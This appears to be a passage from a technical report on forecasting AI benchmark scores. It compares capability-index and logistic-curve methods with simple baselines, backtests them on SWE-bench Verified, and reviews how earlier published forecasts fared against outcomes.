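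The scores alone don't determine the scale's zero point or unit, because adding 1 to every C and D leaves all predictions unchanged, and so does doubling every C and D while halving every α. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed the scale by setting WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1.

To forecast scores on one benchmark, the forecaster extrapolates the frontier's capability and puts the result into the formula. GPT-5's capability was 2.65. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 3.0 and a slope of 2.3, its expected score is σ(2.3 × −0.35), or 31%. If frontier capability grows by 0.55 units over the next year, it reaches 3.20 and the expected score rises to 61%.

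The combined estimate contains information that a single benchmark lacks. Ho and colleagues used it to predict models' time horizons. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models, and it predicted the rest with an R² of 0.85. Using a single benchmark instead gave a median R² of 0.62 across the 18 benchmarks with enough data. SWE-bench Verified had a negative R², which means it predicted worse than guessing the average.

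Borrowed data help least with new benchmarks, where short score histories make them most necessary. Most models score near zero on a new benchmark, where the curve is flat, and Ho and colleagues think that their method probably overestimates the difficulty in such cases. At a pace of 0.55 units a year, overestimating D by 0.2 units delays every forecast date by more than four months.

The other drawback of a capability index is that it treats ability as one number. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, but on GeoBench, which tests whether a model can work out where an image was taken, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Ho and colleagues cite an analysis of nearly the same data in which Greg Burnham found a second component that he called "Claudiness", meaning strong coding combined with weak vision and mathematics.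 If the next record on a coding benchmark comes from a company that specialises in code, a forecast based on general ability will be too low. Ho and colleagues advise checking for this, and suggest that extrapolating the benchmark's own scores may then be better.

A forecaster can plot the benchmark's residuals by developer as a check. When backtesting the method, they should also leave the target benchmark out of the index, since otherwise the index is partly computed from the scores being predicted.

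### When the pace changes

A date fit can fail badly when the pace of progress changes, as it did on the ECI. Epoch AI fitted one line to record-setting non-reasoning models from March 2023 to February 2025 and another to record-setting reasoning models from September 2024 to June 2026. The index rose by 6 points a year on the first line and 14 on the second. The reasoning line also started almost 5 points higher, equal to about nine months of progress at the old pace.

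The non-reasoning line reaches about 144 when extended to 9 June 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 that day, and it scored 162.5, almost 19 points above the line. That gap is nearly as large as the one between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

Suppose the logit of a benchmark's score rises by 0.1 for each ECI point, and a model with an ECI of 150 scores 50%. The old line implies a score of 35% in June 2026, while a model with an ECI of 162.5 would score 78%. The date fit is wrong by 43 percentage points even though the relationship between the benchmark and general ability has not changed.

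Adding an index does not prevent this error, because the line from date to index misses the change too. A fit on pre-training compute would also have had trouble, because that measure leaves out what changed. Epoch AI notes that within a few months, models began to reason at length, developers used more computation for each answer, and they relied more on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from whether its attempts succeed.

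The two-step method makes a failed forecast easier to diagnose. If new models still fall on the curve of score against index, the general pace has changed and the forecaster needs a new line for the index. If they fall off that curve, something specific to the benchmark has changed, such as a better scaffold or training aimed at its tasks. The index also shows a change in pace sooner than a single score history does, because it pools many results. In simulations with moderate noise, Ho and colleagues detected a doubling of pace within two to three months, though their method also raised many false alarms.

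The index is uncertain even on a steady trend. For 9 June 2026, Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval for a new record runs from 158.9 to 166.9. On a benchmark with the same slope of 0.1 per point and a midpoint at 162, that range corresponds to scores from 42% to 62%, without counting the benchmark's own scatter.

Faster growth in a capability index also does not guarantee faster progress on every benchmark. Epoch AI found the acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and developers can therefore train models by reinforcement learning. It found no acceleration on WeirdML, a programming benchmark that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change. But a forecaster who applied the index's new pace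 to WeirdML would probably have predicted too much progress.

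## How large the forecast errors have been

In early 2025, some forecasters used fitted curves to predict what benchmark scores would be a year later, and others used their judgement. Both groups were 6 or 7 points too high on SWE-bench Verified and 16 to 20 points too low on Cybench. A forecaster who assumed that the SWE-bench Verified record would not change would have missed by only 9 points.

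### A sound test

A single backtest can succeed or fail by luck, so the forecaster should repeat it with several cut-offs (the dates at which the data end) and forecast the record for several later dates from each. They should decide which scores count, which curve to fit and how to set the ceiling before looking at any outcome.

Deleting rows dated after a backtest's cut-off can still leave in scores that weren't available at the time. SWE-bench Verified came out on 13 August 2024, but Martinez and Franch (2025), in *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards*, point out that its leaderboard has entries with earlier dates. OpenAI had tested existing agents on the new benchmark, and the leaderboard lists those results under the dates of the agents' older submissions to SWE-bench Lite. A backtest with a cut-off in June 2024 would therefore use scores that nobody had yet. A ceiling based on a 2026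 audit would also use information that a forecaster in 2024 could not have had.

The errors should be reported separately by forecast horizon and by position on the curve, because an average over both mostly reflects which cases happened to be in the sample. They also need something to be compared with. Two plain rules are enough:

- **No change:** the record stays where it is.
- **Straight line:** the record continues along a line through the last few records, up to a maximum of 100%.

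A logistic curve is not worth fitting if it forecasts worse than assuming no change or extending a straight line. Assuming no change is hard to beat over a few weeks or near the top of the scale, and a straight line is hard to beat in the middle of the scale.

### Errors in points and errors in months

On a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, a score p rises at a rate of k · p(1 − p) per year. If a forecast has the right shape but is early by a short time δ, it overstates the score by about k · p(1 − p) · δ. With k = 2.5 per year, roughly the 2024 pace on SWE-bench Verified, a forecast that is one month early is too high by 5.2 points at a score of 50%, 1.9 points at 90% and 1.0 point at 95%.

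Errors in points shrink near saturation for every method, even if the forecaster's timing does not improve. Once the record is 95%, it can't fall and can't exceed 100%, so any forecast between those values will be within 5 points. Errors can be just as small at the bottom of the curve, because a benchmark on which models score 2% may stay near 2% for a year.

Errors in months have the opposite problem, because near the ceiling a 1-point difference in the forecast can move the date of reaching a target by many months. If the fitted curve levels off below the target, it gives no date at all. It is best to report errors in both points and months.

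### SWE-bench Verified from three cut-offs

The next table lists dated records for SWE-bench Verified. It omits the leaderboard's records between April and October 2024.

| Date | Record | Model or agent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 April 2024 | about 20% | SWE-agent with GPT-4 |
| 22 October 2024 | 49% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's scaffold |
| Early December 2024 | 55% | Amazon Q Developer Agent |
| Late December 2024 | 62.2% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, best public scaffold |
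| June 2025 | 74.4% | Refact.ai's agent |
| By 17 July 2025 | 75.2% | ByteDance's agent |
| By 18 September 2025 | 76.8% | Best leaderboard entry |
| 24 November 2025 | 80.9% | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Spring 2026 | 93.9% | Claude Mythos Preview |
| 9 June 2026 | 95.0% | Claude Fable 5 |

The September record comes from *What's in a Benchmark?*, a second study of the leaderboard by Martinez and Franch (2026). The November date is from the listing site There's An AI For That, and the last score is from *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (van Weelie, 2026).

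The first backtest uses the four records up to the end of 2024, whose logits are −1.39, −0.04, 0.20 and 0.50. A least-squares line through these logits has a slope of 2.50 a year and reaches 2.98 at the end of 2025, or a score of 95%. The actual record was 80.9%, so the forecast was 14 points too high. A forecast of no change gives 62%, which is 19 points too low. A straight line through the scores themselves passes 100% in September 2025, and if capped there it is 19 points too high.

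The table repeats this with an earlier and a later cut-off. The logit line uses every record up to the cut-off, and the straight line uses the last four records, or both if there are only two. Brackets show the errors in points.

| Cut-off | Date forecast | Actual record | Logit line | Straight line | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of October 2024 | End of 2024 | 62.2% | 60% (−2) | 59% (−3) | 49% (−13) |
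| End of October 2024 | End of 2025 | 80.9% | 95% (+14) | 100% (+19) | 49% (−32) |
| End of 2024 | 18 September 2025 | 76.8% | 91% (+14) | 100% (+23) | 62% (−15) |
| End of 2024 | End of 2025 | 80.9% | 95% (+14) | 100% (+19) | 62% (−19) |
| End of 2024 | 9 June 2026 | 95.0% | 98% (+3) | 100% (+5) | 62% (−33) |
| 18 September 2025 | End of 2025 | 80.9% | 88% (+7) | 84% (+3) | 77% (−4) |
| 18 September 2025 | 9 June 2026 | 95.0% | 94% (−1) | 93% (−2) | 77% (−18) |

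The logit line came closest in six of the seven rows, but often not by much. Its two-month forecast from October 2024 was practically no better than the straight line's, and both plain rules beat its three-month forecast from September 2025. It did best at horizons of about a year, when the straight line had reached 100% and the record had risen well above its old value.

Both forecasts for June 2026 have small errors in points, but that measure can be misleading. The curve from the end of 2024 reached 80.9% on about 21 May 2025, six months before Claude Opus 4.5 did, and 95.0% in late December 2025, about five and a half months before Claude Fable 5 did. Its error fell from 14 points at the end of 2025 to 3 in June 2026, although its timing had hardly improved between November and June.

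The fit's RMSE on the four scores was only 1.5 points, about a tenth of the later error. The usual 95% prediction interval for a regression with four points runs from 89% to 98% at the end of 2025, and the actual score was well outside it. With the October cut-off, the line passes exactly through its two points, so there are no residuals from which to calculate an interval.

### Reasons for the 14-point miss

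The most obvious possible cause of the error is the ceiling. Epoch AI estimated an error rate of 5–10% in 2025, which suggests a ceiling of about 92.5%. Refitting the four records with that ceiling lowers the forecast for the end of 2025 from 95% to 89%, which removes 6 of the 14 points of error. But models scored 93.9% and 95.0% a few months later, so this ceiling was too low even though it would have improved the forecast.

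A change of pace is the better explanation. The logit of the record rose by 2.5 a year on the line fitted to 2024, but only by about 1.0 a year from late December 2024 to November 2025. It then rose by 2.8 a year until June 2026. The slow stretch looked very much like a ceiling while it lasted. The website There's An AI For That lists five models from four developers with scores between 80.2% and 80.9%, dated from November 2025 to May 2026.

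Part of the fast pace in 2024 came from elicitation. The records of 49% in October and 62.2% in December both used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so better scaffolding probably accounts for most of the 0.54 logits between them, out of a total rise of 1.88 since April. By mid-2025 there was less left to gain from scaffolding. According to the SWE-bench website, mini-SWE-agent, which consists of 100 lines of Python, scored 65% that July, only about 10 points below the leaderboard record at the time.

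The curve beats the plain rules a year ahead only if one widely reported score is left out. OpenAI announced in December 2024 that its o3 model had scored 71.7%, but did not release the model until the following April, so a forecaster would include the score only if dating scores by announcement rather than release. With o3 in the series instead of the 62.2% result, the logit line gives 97% for the end of 2025, which is 16 points too high. Assuming no change gives 72%, which is 9 points too low.

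The forecast is less sensitive to the first score, which is approximate. Raising it from 20% to 22% lowers the forecast by one point. Mixing versions of the benchmark, which this series avoids, would affect the forecast more. OpenAI reported that the best agents on 5 August 2024 scored 20% on the full SWE-bench and 43% on SWE-bench Lite.

Grading can also change after scores are published. *UTBoost* (2025) generated extra tests for SWE-bench Verified and found 169 patches that the original tests had wrongly accepted. Correcting the results changed the rank of 24.4% of the leaderboard's entries. The 169 patches are spread over many entries, so correcting them would move a typical score by much less than 14 points. But the corrections could change which entries count as records, and therefore which scores make up a record series.

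### Forecasts for the end of 2025

Published forecasts are a stronger test than a backtest, because the forecasters could not have adjusted their method to fit the outcome. Two sets of forecasts from around the start of 2025 had nearly the same target date. Pimpale and colleagues made one set for January 2026, and the other comes from an AI Digest survey in which 421 people predicted scores for the end of 2025. Epoch AI describes most respondents as fairly junior, and half expected AI to outperform human workers at every task by 2030.

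The table's column for Pimpale and colleagues shows their high-elicitation forecast where they made one. OSWorld consists of simple computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document.

| Benchmark | Record when the survey was taken | Pimpale and colleagues | Survey median | Record at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
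| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 0.73 (low elicitation) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | No forecast | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | No forecast | 40% | 40.7% |

On the four benchmarks scored in percent, the survey median missed by an average of 10 points, while a forecast of no change would have missed by an average of 30. That is a good result for a one-year forecast, but the median's errors ranged from less than 1 point on FrontierMath to 20 on Cybench. On SWE-bench Verified, the median was only 2 points closer than a forecast of no change.

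The curves did about as well as the survey respondents on SWE-bench Verified and slightly better on Cybench, but much worse on RE-Bench. The curve forecast for RE-Bench was 0.73 and the actual score was 1.13, a miss of 24 percentage points if 1.67, the ceiling that Pimpale and colleagues used, counts as 100%. The survey median for RE-Bench was almost exactly right.

Limited elicitation explains much of the forecast error on RE-Bench. Pimpale and colleagues had scores for only eight models, all from METR, which had not put much effort into getting the models to perform their best. They warned that the forecast might be too conservative as a result. They also warned that most of their data came from before reasoning models and that their method did not account for models using more computation to answer. Both warnings were justified. Forecasters in the survey could use their judgement to allow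 for reasoning models, which was not possible with the fitted curve.

The RE-Bench outcome is a little uncertain. It comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have done better if anyone had tested them. In that case, the survey median would also have been too low.

The low-elicitation forecast for SWE-bench Verified, 54%, was also too low, probably by at least 11 points. Mini-SWE-agent, which is not identical to the scaffold used for the forecast but is also simple, had already scored 65% half a year before the target date. Pimpale and colleagues had expected a gap of 33 points between simple and elaborate scaffolds in January 2026, but the gap in July 2025 was about 10. Newer models evidently depended less on elaborate scaffolds, and a curve fitted to older models with one fixed scaffold did not capture that change.

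Cybench is the clearest miss in the survey. Few forecasters gave reasons, but from those who did, Epoch AI guesses at two mistakes. Some forecasters reasoned that the benchmark was hard and did not extrapolate the existing trend. Others expected companies to avoid reporting high scores on a cybersecurity test because such scores would attract scrutiny. Curve fitting prevents the first mistake, but the fitted curve was also 16 points too low, so neglecting the trend cannot fully explain the error. The most likely reasons that both the survey and the curve were too low are reasoning models and later work on elicitation, which had been limited on Cybench until then. The scores alone cannot separate the effects of the two.

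On SWE-bench Verified, where both forecasts were too high, Epoch AI doubts that flawed tasks held the record to about 80%, since 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one model across its own runs. Later records confirm that higher scores were possible. Slower progress than forecast is again the better explanation. Pimpale and colleagues expected 90% around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. Claude Mythos Preview had reached 93.9% by May, according to LLM Stats. Their forecast was 6 points too high in January but only a month or two early for the 90% mark.

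The survey first gave the SWE-bench Verified record as 55%, and its organisers updated this to o3's 71.7% several weeks later, so some forecasters started from the wrong record. Starting from the lower figure would normally lower a forecast, so the median might otherwise have been further above the outcome.

Forecast errors can also change when a recorded outcome is corrected. Epoch AI first reported the OSWorld record as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%, which raised the survey's error from 6 points to 13.

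### Forecasts of when a benchmark will be solved

AI 2027 and Epoch AI predicted dates rather than scores. In April 2025, AI 2027 extrapolated a logistic curve to predict that RE-Bench scores would reach 1.5, which it defined as saturation, "sometime in 2026". AI 2027 also said that the forecast by Pimpale and colleagues was probably too conservative because of its underlying data. Pimpale and colleagues expected a score of 1 around December 2026, but the record score had passed 1 by the end of 2025.

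The record of 1.13 at the end of 2025 was well short of saturation but compatible with the 2026 forecast. With a ceiling of 2.0, the middle of AI 2027's range, the logit of the record rose from −0.82 to 0.26 during 2025. A score of 1.5 has a logit of 1.10, so at the same pace the record would reach it after another nine months, in about October 2026. With a ceiling of 1.67, the same calculation gives early 2027. These dates rest on two scores from different models, so they serve only as a check on whether the forecast was still plausible.

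Other forecasters leaned towards the later date. On the public forecasting website Metaculus, 13 forecasters gave a median of 31 March 2027 for the question *When will an AI achieve an score of 1.5 or higher* (2025), and the middle half of the distribution ran from September 2026 to October 2027. The question allows time budgets between 8 and 32 hours, whereas AI 2027's graph used 16 hours for each model, so the two forecasts could resolve on different dates even if everyone agreed about the models.

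In September 2025, Epoch AI wrote that, on current trends, AI would solve SWE-bench in 2026, RE-Bench in 2027, and FrontierMath "as early as 2027". Its S-curves had 90% prediction intervals that assumed normally distributed residuals, and Epoch warned that its overall uncertainty was wider.

The forecast for SWE-bench came true, at least for the Verified version. The record reached 95.0% in June 2026, which is at or above the ceiling implied by Epoch AI's own estimate of the error rate. This is only weak support for the S-curve, because the straight line from September 2025 in the backtest above gives 93% for the same date and would also have led to a forecast of 2026.

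The FrontierMath forecast is harder to score because the test changed. No model could have solved the original version in 2027 or any other year, because many of its problems were faulty. If Claude Fable 5's 88% on the hardest tier of the corrected version counts as solving it, progress was faster than Epoch AI expected, but that version did not exist when Epoch AI made the forecast.

Epoch AI also gave no score at which a benchmark counts as solved. This makes little difference for SWE-bench Verified, where the top score passed both 90% and 95% in 2026. It matters more for RE-Bench, where Epoch AI set the ceiling at 1.5. A logistic curve never reaches its ceiling, so "solved" has to mean some score below it, such as 1.35 (90% of the ceiling) or 1.43 (95%).

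### The 2021 forecasts for MATH and MMLU

The largest well-known miss comes from a contest that Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, organised in August 2021. Professional forecasters predicted what the record scores on several benchmarks would be in June 2022. On MATH, a set of competition problems, they predicted 12.7%, and the record was 50.3%. On MMLU, they predicted 57.1%, and the record was 67.5%.

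These forecasters used judgement, but MATH would have been hard to forecast with a fitted curve too. The best score had been about 7%, at the flat bottom of the curve, where early scores are little help in predicting when the steep part will begin. The best MMLU score was already in the middle, and the forecast error was about a quarter as large.

Much of the error on MATH came from elicitation, the way the model was used. Google's Minerva, a language model further trained on mathematical text, held the record. It scored 33.6% when it gave one answer to each problem, and 50.3% when it produced many answers and submitted the most common one. This difference accounts for about 17 of the 38 points of error. The rest came from faster progress than the forecasters expected. The ceiling did not contribute to the error, since neither the forecast nor the outcome was close to it.

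Steinhardt's group then made its own forecasts for 2023. According to Pimpale and colleagues, the group considered factors such as the available training data and progress in algorithms, as well as the scores.

### How many independent tests there are

The errors above come from dozens of forecasts, but these were mostly tested against the same outcomes. The survey, the curves of Pimpale and colleagues, and four rows of the backtest were all tested against the SWE-bench Verified record in the second half of 2025. If Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.5 two months later, all the end-of-2025 errors would have changed.

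Five benchmarks in one year provide much less evidence than five independent tests would, because a few companies set nearly all the records in 2025 and the same shift to reasoning models affected every benchmark in the survey. Each benchmark still added some information of its own, since the forecasts were too high for SWE-bench Verified and too low for Cybench and OSWorld.

Formal backtests have the same weakness. The backtest by Pimpale and colleagues based its errors for record-setting models on only a few of its 38 models, and some of its test windows were as short as two months. They acknowledge that this is little evidence about longer horizons, but they used the method to forecast about a year ahead. In the SWE-bench Verified backtest, the October 2024 curve missed by 2 points after two months and by 14 points after 14 months, so a short test window can make a method look far more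 reliable than it is at the horizon being forecast.

For forecasts about a year ahead, the evidence therefore comes from roughly three episodes: the contest of 2021–2022, the benchmark forecasts for 2025, and the extrapolations of METR's time horizons, where a straight line on a logarithmic scale and a logistic curve were both far too low. Three episodes are too few to check whether forecasters' intervals have the right width. If intervals meant to contain 80% of outcomes contained only half, three independent outcomes would still all fall inside them one time in eight. It would take around 20 independent outcomes to tell 80% from 50% reliably. Collecting that many would take decades at one episode every year or two, so they would have to come from backtests on many older benchmarks whose models and dates overlap as little as possible.
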